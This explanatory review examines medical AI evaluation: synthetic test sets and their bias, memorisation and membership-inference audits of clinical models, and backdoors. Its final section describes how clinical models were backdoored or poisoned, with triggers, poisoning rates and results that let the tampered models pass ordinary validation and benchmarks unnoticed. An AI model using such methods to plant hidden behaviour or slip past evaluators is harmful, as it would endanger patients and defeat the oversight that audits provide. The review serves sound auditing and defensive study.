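A hospital that tests its model on synthetic patients faces two sources of error. Sampling error shrinks as the hospital generates more patients, but generator bias stays the same. If that bias adds 5 points to a true accuracy of 80%, the synthetic test will give an accuracy of about 85%, with a margin of error of 0.25 points.

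Also, the generator was trained on only 200 real patients. If too many of them happen to have diabetes, too many of the synthetic patients will too. Part of the original sampling error therefore becomes generator bias, which the standard error formula does not account for.

Even so, the synthetic test can be more accurate. In this example, it is more accurate on average if its bias is below about 2.8 points. That limit would rise to about 8.9 points with only 20 real patients and fall to 0.9 with 2,000. Synthetic tests are therefore most useful where real patients are scarce.

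### Testing on small groups

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for synthetic test sets with 3S Testing, a method for measuring performance in groups with few test records. The method fits a generator to the real test set, produces many synthetic people from the small group, and scores the model on them.

This makes better use of the other records, though it adds no new information about the group. One of the datasets was an American census sample, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. If the test set includes only about 20 people of one race, the generator can use the other 2,000 or so to learn how income depends on education and working hours. It can then use those relationships to generate more records for the small group. The estimate will be wrong if the relationships are different in that group.

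To check the method, van Breugel and colleagues compared its estimates with the model's accuracy on a much larger set of real records. Across five medical and financial datasets, it generally came closer than the small test set alone for minority groups. The choice of generator mattered enormously, though. These were the average errors on the census data, in percentage points:

| Group's share of the records | CTGAN (adversarial network) | Normalizing flow | TVAE (variational autoencoder) |
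|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.28 | 16.25 | 25.93 |
| 9% | 17.64 | 26.35 | 35.40 |
| 3% | 2.96 | 20.50 | 24.05 |
| 1% | 1.14 | 27.14 | 33.00 |
| 1% | 1.03 | 26.04 | 37.69 |

Even the best generator was off by nearly 18 points for the second-largest group. The researchers could have picked it without knowing these errors, because its records were also the closest to a held-back set of real records. But small differences in closeness went with large differences in error. On one scale, where zero means identical, CTGAN scored 0.03 and the normalizing flow 0.09.

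The researchers also train several generators from different random starting points and use the spread of their results as a margin of error. In their tests, these margins included the true accuracy more often than the usual margins for real data. When a group had fewer than ten real people, the margins grew to 10 to 20 points wide, a sign that more data was needed. However, generators of the same type, trained on the same records, can all make the same mistake, which the spread will not show.

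3S Testing can also simulate another population. The researchers trained models and a generator on American prostate cancer patients, then gave the generator a few characteristics of British patients and had it fill in the rest. The resulting accuracy estimates for Britain were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for scores on the American test patients. Testing on the synthetic patients also ranked the models correctly. Like reweighting, this method assumes that the remaining characteristics and the outcome depend on the known characteristics in the same way in both countries. The assumption failed when the generator received only one British characteristic. The researchers had also selected patients so that half of each group had died, which removed any difference in death rates but would be impossible for a user without British outcomes.

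### When the model and generator share training data

The test becomes circular if a developer fits the generator to the model's own training records, which may be tempting because they usually outnumber the records held back from training. Suppose that, by chance, eight of the ten training patients with a rare blood type returned to hospital. The model learns to predict readmission for anyone with that blood type, and the generator learns the same false pattern and reproduces it in the synthetic patients. The test then scores the model's mistaken predictions as correct, whereas held-back records would probably have exposed the mistake.

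When van Breugel and colleagues tried this on the census data, it helped with small groups and often hurt with large ones. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for one of their models, a set of decision trees built by gradient boosting:

| Group's share | Approximate number in the real test set | Error of the real test | Error of the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 1.19 | 7.37 |
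| 9% | 190 | 2.56 | 3.44 |
| 3% | 63 | 4.53 | 2.60 |
| 1% | 21 | 6.51 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 21 | 7.73 | 2.23 |

Sampling error explains most of the pattern. With 21 people and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone produces an average error of roughly 7 points, so the generator had a lot of error to remove. With 1,800 people, the estimate from the real test data was already accurate to about a point, and using the generator made it less accurate. The same thing happened in the largest group for five of the seven models. The researchers conclude that a better generator outweighs the bias from sharing data, but their results support this only for the smaller groups. The experiment also cannot show how much of the 7.37 points came from the shared records and how much from ordinary faults in the generator.

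### What theory can guarantee

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derived a limit on how far a model's true error rate can fall below its error on synthetic records. Their method still needs some labelled real records, preferably several hundred. It divides the space of possible records into regions, each centred on one real record, and compares the model's mistakes on the synthetic and real records in each region. With unlimited data, the result is simple:

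true error ≥ (error on synthetic records) − (average difference in loss between synthetic and real records in the same region)

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If a model is wrong on 20% of synthetic records and the average difference in loss is 0.06, its true error is at least 14%. A worse generator usually increases this difference and weakens the guarantee. In a simulation, moving the generator further from the true distribution widened the gap between the guaranteed and true error from 1.5 to 3.7 points.

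With limited data, the formula becomes

true error ≥ (√(F − ε − B + D) − √D)²

where F is the error on synthetic records and ε is the average difference in loss. D allows for the limited number of synthetic records and B for the limited number of real ones. Generating more records shrinks D towards zero but leaves B alone. With 500 equally weighted regions, each containing one real record, B is √(ln(1/0.2) / (2 × 500)), or 4 points, at roughly 80% confidence.

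The proof also implies that F − ε cannot exceed the model's region-weighted error on the real records. So the evidence of the model's mistakes comes from the real records, and the generator mainly helps to set each region's weight. This is useful if the labelled sample has the wrong mix of patients, but the guarantee then depends on the generator getting the mix right.

In one experiment, Hoang Thanh and colleagues tested models that predict which customers of a Portuguese bank will open a savings deposit. One model had a true error of 10.7%. Testing it on synthetic customers gave an error of 18.6%, almost 8 points too high, even though repeated runs differed by only about 0.1 points. The new method gave a lower limit of 10.1% for the true error. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, the limit was always below the true error, by at most 4.5 points.

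These conditions were generous because the researchers fitted the generator to the same large set of real records they used to calculate the true error, and anyone with those records could measure the error directly. When they instead fitted three generators to a small dataset, plain synthetic testing gave estimates of 36% to 47% for one neural network's error, which was actually 10.5%. The lower limits were still sensible, at 8.3% to 9.3%, as one would expect if they depend mainly on the real records. The researchers also based their advice about the method's settings partly on comparisons with the true error, which a real user would not know.

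An auditor can use a lower limit on the error to reject a model but not to approve one. If a hospital tolerates errors in 5% of cases, it can reject a model whose error is guaranteed to be at least 10%. If the guaranteed minimum is only 2%, the hospital still can't approve the model, because the true error could be 30%. Hoang Thanh and colleagues list the lack of an upper limit among the weaknesses of their method.

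### Choosing between lung-screening models

A hospital choosing a product may need to know only how the models rank. Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, tested whether synthetic lung scans can provide that ranking. They compared five public vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 85,021 synthetic image slices and 26,085 real ones from seven public datasets. The models had to detect a nodule (a small growth that may be cancer), estimate its size and name the lung lobe containing it. The researchers showed each slice in four ways: plain, with a box around the nodule, with the nodule outlined, and with both.

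The synthetic scans combined simulation with a fitted generative model. A program placed copies of real nodule shapes at plausible positions in patients' scans, so the labels were known in advance. The generative model then redrew the images.

| Task | Average rank correlation with real scans | Best model correctly identified | Same, without nodules from the test dataset | Average score lost by following the synthetic ranking |
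|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a nodule | 0.98 | 4 of 4 settings | 26 of 28 | 0.002 |
| Estimating its size | 0.98 | 4 of 4 settings | 19 of 28 | 0.070 |
| Naming the lobe | 0.80 | 0 of 4 settings | 0 of 28 | 0.138 |

The models ranked in almost the same order on synthetic scans as on real ones for nodule detection and size. For identifying the lobe, the rankings agreed only partly, and the top model on synthetic scans was never the top model on real ones. When the slices showed the nodule's outline, a hospital following the synthetic ranking would have chosen a model with an F1 score, averaged over the lobes, of 0.57 on real scans instead of one with 0.77.

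The last two columns come from a check for circularity. The synthetic nodules were copied from the same public datasets that supplied the real test scans, so Tushar and Rubin left out the nodules from one dataset at a time and tested the ranking on that dataset. The ranking still worked well for detection, so the shared nodules do not explain that success, though the surrounding lungs may still have come from scans in those datasets.

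The correlations also overstate the successes. In three of the four detection settings, a box or outline appeared only when there was a nodule, so a model could do well by answering "yes" whenever it saw a marking. Elsewhere, a correct ranking identified the best of a weak group. On plain slices, the best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on slices with and without nodules) was 0.653, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For size, only two of the five models did much better than giving the same answer every time.

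To find out why the lobe task was different, Tushar and Rubin used pairs of synthetic scans with the same nodule in two different patients. Performance on detection and size depended more on where the nodule came from, while performance on the lobe task depended more on the surrounding scan, presumably because a model has to recognise the anatomy to name the lobe. A hospital could make this comparison without real labels and treat the result as a warning, but three tasks are too few to show that the warning is reliable.

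### How can anyone check a synthetic test?

Labelled real scans let Tushar and Rubin discover that the lobe ranking was wrong. A hospital without such scans would have seen a clear winner and had no direct way to discover the mistake. The main objection to synthetic test sets is that they are used when real data is missing, but checking them requires real data.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that, with synthetic data in general, an analyst usually can't tell which properties of the real records it preserves. The data holder could check by running the same analysis on both datasets, but then it could simply publish the real result. They also describe a circular dependency in training on synthetic data. Developers use synthetic records because they lack data from the patients they care about, and without that data they can't tell whether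 the synthetic records helped.

Kulynych and colleagues exclude testing models on simulated data from their analysis, but both points apply to it. A hospital with labelled patients and permission to run the model can publish the model's real score. Without labelled patients, nobody can measure the generator's bias.

A small real sample only partly solves this. Suppose a model scores 85% on 100,000 synthetic patients and 80% on 200 real ones. Subtracting the estimated bias of 5 points from the synthetic score gives 80%, the same result as using the real patients alone, with the same standard error of 2.8 points. Prediction-powered inference does better because it compares a machine label with a doctor's label for the same record, whereas a synthetic patient has no real counterpart. The sample can still reveal a large bias, such as the 25-point errors in the census data.

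### Privacy noise and rare patients

Synthetic records can also reveal private information. According to Kulynych and colleagues, an attacker can reconstruct most patients' secret details from accurate enough answers to about as many questions as there are patients. This is true whether the answers come from a database or from synthetic records. A hospital therefore cannot make its synthetic records accurate in every respect and still keep its real patients' details private.

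The strictest protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what the hospital releases. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The simplest method adds random noise to each count. With ε = 1 for a single count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. But a generator needs many counts, and dividing the same ε equally among 100 of them raises each count's standard deviation to about 141 patients. A count of 3,000 people with diabetes is still accurate to about 5%, while a count of three people with a rare disease becomes meaningless. Better methods add less noise, but small counts still have the largest relative errors.

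Fields and colleagues found that adding differential privacy with ε = 1 made models trained on their synthetic records worse on every measure, with the largest further loss in recall (also called sensitivity). With a smaller ε, the models were unusable.

Patients with rare conditions can disappear from synthetic data even without this noise. Ilaty and colleagues note that variational autoencoders tend to smooth away rare conditions. As a precaution, they merge rare categories into "Other", using a threshold of five records, before describing the data to a language model. A test set made this way may contain nobody with a particular rare disease, so a model could miss every such patient without its score dropping.

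### What a synthetic test can support

The objection is strongest against a claim about a model's exact accuracy at a particular hospital. Other claims need less from the generator.

To show that a model has a particular fault, an evaluator needs only realistic examples with correct labels, and their proportions need not match those in real data. If a model detects a nodule in one scan and misses the same nodule in another, a radiologist can compare the two images and judge whether the failure is genuine. Synthetic data suit this kind of test well because the evaluator can change one thing at a time, but they cannot show how often the fault will occur in real patients.

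As with unlabelled records, ranking models is easier than scoring one. The hospital can check whether real and synthetic patients give the same ranking by scoring, say, ten existing models on both and publishing the results. If the results agree closely, outsiders have some reason to trust the synthetic score of an eleventh model. This also answers part of the objection, because the hospital does the comparison once and any number of developers can then use the test set.

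However, the eleventh model has to resemble the other ten. In the lung study, the synthetic scans undervalued one model, BiomedCLIP, which matches an image to a list of descriptions. The other four write an answer in words. A hospital that had checked its synthetic scans only on models that write answers might not have noticed the problem.

The hospital can also design the synthetic records for a purpose it knows in advance. Kulynych and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau released artificial records that preserve selected population counts and have a proven privacy limit. Such guarantees exist mainly for simple statistics, such as the number of people with a given combination of two or three characteristics. A neural network's accuracy may depend on far more complicated patterns, so preserving these counts does not guarantee a correct score.

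A synthetic test alone cannot establish a model's AUROC or calibration at the private hospital, or its safety for patients with rare conditions. Developers who publish a synthetic score should say which records the generator was trained on and whether the model was trained on them too. They should also report how other models scored on both the real and the synthetic patients, if the hospital has made that comparison.

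## How can an auditor tell whether a model has memorised patients?

A model that correctly guesses that a patient has tuberculosis may have memorised that patient's record or learned the usual signs of the disease. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old. Tuberculosis is a reasonable inference if the patient has a cough and is losing weight. But if the record mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, a model that still predicts tuberculosis has probably memorised the diagnosis during training.

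Most cases are less clear, because common illnesses follow predictable courses. A model can predict that someone on insulin will have another blood sugar test, even if that person was not in its training data. The auditor needs to run the same memorisation test on training patients and on similar patients held out of training. General medical knowledge helps equally with both groups, so a higher success rate on the training patients is a sign of memorisation.

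An outsider usually can't make this comparison, because it requires both groups' records and a list of who was in which group. For private data, only the hospital has these. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose to test EHRMamba2 partly because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, whereas other released models were trained on records the researchers could not see.

### Completing a record

An auditor can test for memorisation most directly by giving the model part of a training patient's record and comparing its continuation with what really came next. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained their own models on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients to predict the next token in a record. The tokens stand for diagnoses, drugs, test results or the time between events.

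The researchers chose 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, gave the model up to 400 tokens of each history and had it predict the next 100. More history improved the predictions for both groups. A gap in token accuracy between the groups appeared only later in training, when the model had at least 320 tokens of history, and it was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

A study of language models produced more worrying numbers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026, trained two existing language models further on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They then gave the models the start of each training record and counted how often the continuation contained 30 consecutive tokens from the original:

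| Model | Length of the prompt | Before training on Yale records | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| Llama 3 | 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 50 tokens | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 500 tokens | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The researchers deliberately left identifying details in the training records. Across 10,000 outputs, Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 of these details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the training records, the researchers also found 98 sensitive details of other kinds, such as a history of substance abuse.

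However, Li and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, not with its performance on held-out patients. A model trained on Yale records also learns the hospital's standard phrases and the names of doctors who sign many reports, which it could reproduce for new patients, so the increases in the table may include some general learning. The team had kept 3,000 other Yale patients out of training, and running the same test on their records would have shown how much of the increases came from general learning.

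The study also found that a common safeguard, ending training once a model's predictions for held-out patients stop improving, doesn't reliably prevent memorisation. In the Yale experiment, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but those predictions kept improving until the seventh. Later training doesn't necessarily erase memorised material either. In a separate test on clinical guidelines, up to 87% of the memorised passages were the same before and after further training on medical exam questions.

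### Eliciting a diagnosis

A model can also reveal a sensitive fact without reproducing the record. To test for this, Stibbe and colleagues chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression. They gave the model the shortest opening that distinguished each patient's record from those of all the training patients, then generated 20 continuations. Such an opening identifies the patient but contains few medical clues, such as a prescription for antidepressants. They repeated the test on patients without depression. These are the shares of continuations that included the diagnosis, for the version of the model that predicted held-out records best:

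| Patients | In the training data | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| With depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model mentioned depression about five percentage points more often for patients who had it than for those who didn't. The difference was about the same for training and held-out patients, so general patterns are enough to explain it. An auditor who had only the training patients couldn't make this comparison and might conclude that the model was leaking their records. Among patients with depression, the model mentioned the diagnosis 0.5 percentage points less often for training patients than for held-out patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 1.6 points more.

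The test could still have missed some memorisation. The researchers generated at most 1,000 tokens, but for about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after the 1,000th token. Even if the model had reproduced these records perfectly, the output might have ended before the diagnosis.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a similar test on EHRMamba2 but did not compare training patients with held-out ones. They tried to elicit diagnoses of infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. The model's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 with only demographic information, and between 0.72 and 0.75 with the first 50 entries of the record. The increase could be due to memorisation, but a model should also predict better when it has more information.

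The researchers therefore examined individual cases. One patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which they considered a sensible inference. In another case, the input was little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls and a short emergency visit, yet 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse, which the researchers flagged as suspicious. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the prediction may reflect a general pattern.

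To investigate suspected memorisation, researchers changed an identifying detail, such as the patient's age, and ran the test again. If the model has memorised one person, a small change should make the predicted diagnosis disappear. In the two cases they describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests general learning. Outside auditors can use this test without held-out patients, but they still need the record of the person in question. The test can also mislead, because a prediction based on general learning may depend on age for good medical reasons.

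### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on its patients with HIV, anyone who could show that a person's record was in the training data would learn the diagnosis.

The usual method measures how well the model predicts the text of the record. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

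loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on training records, so an unusually low loss suggests that a record was among them.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether loss can identify the training data of Llemr, a language model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV patients. It compares 10,000 question-answer pairs from the training data with 10,000 held-out pairs. The average loss was 1.962 for the training pairs and 2.216 for the held-out pairs, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 14% and 11%. But the loss varied so much between individual pairs that the AUROC for telling the two groups apart was only 0.539. Rewording the questions and answers barely changed this.

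At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out examples, the test correctly flagged 1.46% of the training examples. It flagged 146 training examples and 100 held-out ones, so a flagged example had a 59% chance of being from the training data. That chance was so high only because half of the examples came from training. If one candidate in 100 did, a flag would raise the chance from 1% to about 1.5%.

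A patient may be easier to identify than a single question and answer, because many weak signals can add up. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) examines heart recordings, which developers cut into many similar segments. It argues that testing single segments is not meaningful, and combines the results for each person. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2 using up to 1,024 tokens of each record and found no significant difference between training and held-out patients.

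### Canaries

Real medical facts are always partly predictable. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting a canary, a random marker, in the training data before training begins. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. In one experiment, they added "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of news articles and trained a language model on it. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them. Their measure of memorisation is called exposure:

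exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30, the maximum. Without memorisation, a typical canary would rank about halfway down the list, for an exposure of about 1. Ranking can also detect memorisation too weak for the model to write out the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same comparison for this reason.

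Stibbe and colleagues adapted the idea to patients' records. They randomly gave each patient a label, A or B, and placed it at the end of the record. Half of the patients received each label. They then trained a second model on these records with the same settings as the first. After training, they gave it each record without the label and calculated

canary score = 2 × (probability of the patient's real label) − 1

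where the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 for one patient. The score is 0.2 if the patient's label is A and −0.2 if it is B. Medical knowledge can't help with a random label, so without memorisation the positive and negative scores should balance out. The audit also measured the share of patients with a score above 0.1 minus the share with a score below −0.1, called the excess here.

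| Model | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients | Excess, training patients | Excess, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| At its best on held-out records | 0.549 | 0.500 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.498 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Overfitted on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 | 98.7% | −0.2% |

The AUROC here is the chance that the model gives label A a higher probability for a patient labelled A than for one labelled B. It rose from 0.512 to 0.549 for training patients but stayed near 0.5 for held-out ones, which is clear evidence that the model memorised something about its training patients.

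The effect was weak, though. At the model's best, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1, but 22,311 scored below −0.1. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the high scores, and nobody could tell which ones came from memorisation. Only one of 228,508 patients scored above 0.5, and one scored below −0.5.

### What the overfitted model proves

A weak result on the canary test can mean that the model memorised little or that the test doesn't work. To check the test, the researchers deliberately overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients. The test recovered their labels almost perfectly, so it can detect strong memorisation.

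The same model gave one label a probability above 75% for 81% of the held-out patients, but it was right only about half the time. High confidence is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the model is also right more often than chance.

The control doesn't show the smallest amount of memorisation the test can detect in a few patients. Carlini and colleagues recommend planting some canaries once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times, which would give an auditor a scale between the two extremes. Stibbe and colleagues also used an overfitted model to check the record-completion test, but report no such check for the depression test.

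### Why canaries need the developer's help

A canary, like a backdoor, has to be in the data before training, so an auditor can't add one to a finished model. The developer has to plant the canaries or give the auditor the records and training code. Either way, somebody may have to pay for a second training run, because a hospital may not want to use a model trained on the canaries' random labels.

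The canary result applies to the second model, which was trained with canaries, and an outsider has to trust that the developer trained both models in the same way. In the MIMIC-IV audit, the two models performed similarly, with a mean AUROC over five clinical tasks of 0.817 without canaries and 0.815 with them. This makes the canary result a reasonable guide to the original model, but not a direct measurement of it.

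### Auditing a finished model

If nobody planted canaries, an auditor can compare records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, liken this to an observational study, whereas a canary audit resembles a randomised trial. The two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the known training records are books from before 2020 and the others are from after 2023. Anyone could separate them by vocabulary, so an audit that ignored this difference would report a leak even if the model's output did not depend on its training data.

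If an auditor compares hospital patients from 2020 whose records trained the model with new patients from 2026, the names of new drugs may reveal which group a record belongs to. Cebere and colleagues therefore estimate how easily someone could separate the groups from the records alone, then correct the audit for that difference. The correction becomes less informative as the groups overlap less.

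In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) instead predict how the model would have scored held-out records that resembled the training data. They check the method on outside records whose scores they know, estimate how much it overestimates the leak and subtract that amount. *PANORAMIA* (2024) replaces the missing held-out records with synthetic ones from a generator fitted to known training records. This can also cause false alarms, since the model may respond differently to synthetic records just because they are unrealistic.

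All three methods need some known training records, so an outsider would still need the hospital's help to audit a private model. But the hospital could help after training, without building a second model.

The audit measures leakage across a group and cannot prove that one person's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that proof requires a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. Researchers can measure that rate by training models without the record, but an outsider cannot do this for a large commercial model.

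### What a null result means

The depression test found no excess disclosure, but the canary test found memorisation in a model trained on the same patients with the same settings. A null result from one test is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing. The depression result supports a narrower conclusion, that this test is unlikely to extract an average excess of more than about 1.6 points from the best version of the model.

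An average can also hide serious leaks about a few people. Suppose the model had memorised three of the 300 training patients so well that every continuation revealed their depression. The overall disclosure rate would rise by only about 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. If the model had memorised the same share (1%) of the roughly 28,000 training patients with depression, it would expose about 280 people.

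A null result for one model also does not apply to others. The MIMIC-IV models had 49.5 million parameters, while the Yale models had about 160 times as many, and Li and colleagues found that larger models memorise more. They also note that they did not try the strongest attacks, so even the high rates they found are not a worst case.

A privacy audit can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but it can't establish an upper limit. An upper limit requires a guarantee built into training, such as differential privacy.

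A hospital can reasonably use a null result to choose between two versions of a model, or as one reason to let approved users query it. It is a poor basis for publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can try better attacks later and the hospital can't take them back.

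## Why does ordinary validation miss a backdoor?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, define this with two conditions. Let f be a sound model, g a version with a backdoor, x an ordinary record and B(x) the same record with the trigger added. In slightly simplified form, the conditions are:

g(x) = f(x) for almost every ordinary record x

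g(B(x)) = t

Here t is the output the attacker wants. In the earlier readmission example, B adds two unrelated laboratory codes on the same day, and t is "low risk". Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding records that contain the trigger and are labeled t. The model can fit both the poisoned records and the clean ones, because the trigger distinguishes them.

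### Clean accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test records that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of records with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's output. This rate should count only records that would get a different output without the trigger. Suppose 90% of patients stay out of hospital and the attacker wants the model to predict that outcome. If all records were counted, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would appear to have an attack success rate of 90%.

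Evaluators measure accuracy on ordinary records and attack success rate on records containing the backdoor's trigger, so neither score limits the other. Two models can give identical outputs on every ordinary record and have attack success rates of 0% and 100%. They would also have the same AUROC, calibration and separate scores for men and women, since evaluators calculate all of these from ordinary records.

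Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs containing a pattern similar but not identical to the trigger. It was high in their experiments, so a tester who happened to try something close to the trigger would probably have seen nothing unusual.

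### Could a test set contain the trigger by chance?

If a trigger occurs naturally in a share p of records, the probability that a test set of n records contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs in one record per million, a test set of 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of containing it. An evaluator would need about three million records for a 95% chance. Thirty hospitals with 10,000 records each would together have a 26% chance. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally.

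Even if the trigger does turn up, the score will barely change. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were readmitted and the model's AUROC is 0.80. At worst, the trigger moves one readmitted patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom, which the evaluator would see as one more wrong prediction among many. That patient belongs to 9,000 of the nine million pairs of readmitted and non-readmitted patients used to calculate the AUROC, so the AUROC falls by 0.001, well within its standard error of about 0.009.

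A much more common trigger could also go unnoticed. If one in 100 patients had it, among both those who were readmitted and those who weren't, and the model ranked all of them at the bottom, the AUROC would fall only from 0.80 to about 0.794. Scoring those 100 patients separately would expose the problem, but the evaluator would have to think of grouping patients by that pair of laboratory codes.

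A backdoor can even raise a model's score in internal validation. If the poisoned records entered the hospital's database before the developer set aside the test set, some of them will be in the test set with the attacker's false labels, and the model will be marked correct for giving the attacker's answer. An external test set avoids this, but it still doesn't contain the trigger. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof wouldn't help either, because the score they certify is genuine even when the model has a backdoor.

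### Backdoors that researchers have put into clinical models

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained four kinds of model on MIMIC-III records to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. The trigger was a pattern of missing values, which is hard to spot because staff in an emergency leave many measurements unrecorded. Poisoning 0.4% of the training records gave the attack a 98% success rate against the simplest model.

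They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. Guessing would score 0.115 on these patients. On records with the trigger, poisoning 2% of the training data lowered the score by as much as 0.45, and all four models did worse than guessing. On ordinary records, the score fell by only about 0.01 on average. Calibration hardly changed either, as the curves of the sound and backdoored models differed by at most 0.04.

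A tester could not have found this trigger by trying every pattern of missing values. Each record had 17 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 816 cells that could be filled or empty, which allows more than 10²⁴⁵ patterns. But the attack is hard to carry out on a model that doesn't use information about which values are missing. Poisoning 5% of the data to hide deaths also damaged performance on ordinary records, because the training set had few deaths.

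Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, predicted the same outcome from doctors' and nurses' notes in MIMIC-III. They tested four language models on 3,107 hospital visits, 359 of which ended in death:

| Model | AUROC without backdoor | AUROC with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

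On ordinary notes, nobody could pick out the backdoored models from these AUROCs. One of them even scored higher than its sound counterpart.

In a further test on ClinicalBERT, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, both at making the model predict survival for patients who died and at making it predict death for patients who survived. The second result is stronger evidence of a backdoor, because the model in the first may have missed many deaths even without a trigger. It was right for 89.5% of ordinary visits, while predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 88.4%. The two versions also had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.91 on ordinary notes, so the tampering was harder to notice in one than in the other.

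In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical language model, on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. After poisoning, the model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder, for diarrhoea instead of the correct answer, loperamide.

Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures of text quality can hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones, and their results support this for fluency and coherence. But ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after poisoned training, and to 0.31 when the researchers edited the model's weights instead. The attack targeted the same questions used in the test, and the "trigger words" were the wrong treatments in the answers. An evaluator who asked about diarrhoea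 could have found the fault without knowing any secret pattern, so the study is weaker evidence about hidden triggers than the two mortality studies.

### Newer models and medical benchmarks

More recent experiments show that exam-style benchmarks can also miss tampering that needs no trigger. In Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, the researchers trained GPT-4o on harmful answers to questions about MIMIC-III patients. It went on to recommend vaccination for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% after training on clean answers. In a separate version, recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60%. These were the models' scores on three public tests of medical knowledge:

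| Training topic | MedQA, clean / poisoned | MedMCQA, clean / poisoned | PubMedQA, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
| Drug combinations | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as on the same level. Two of the nine differences, 3.7 points for vaccination on MedMCQA and 6.5 for drug combinations on PubMedQA, are more than three times their standard errors, so the poisoning probably did some measurable damage. But an auditor could see this only by comparing the poisoned model with a clean version of the same model. An auditor with only the poisoned model would find 61.2% unremarkable, since one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

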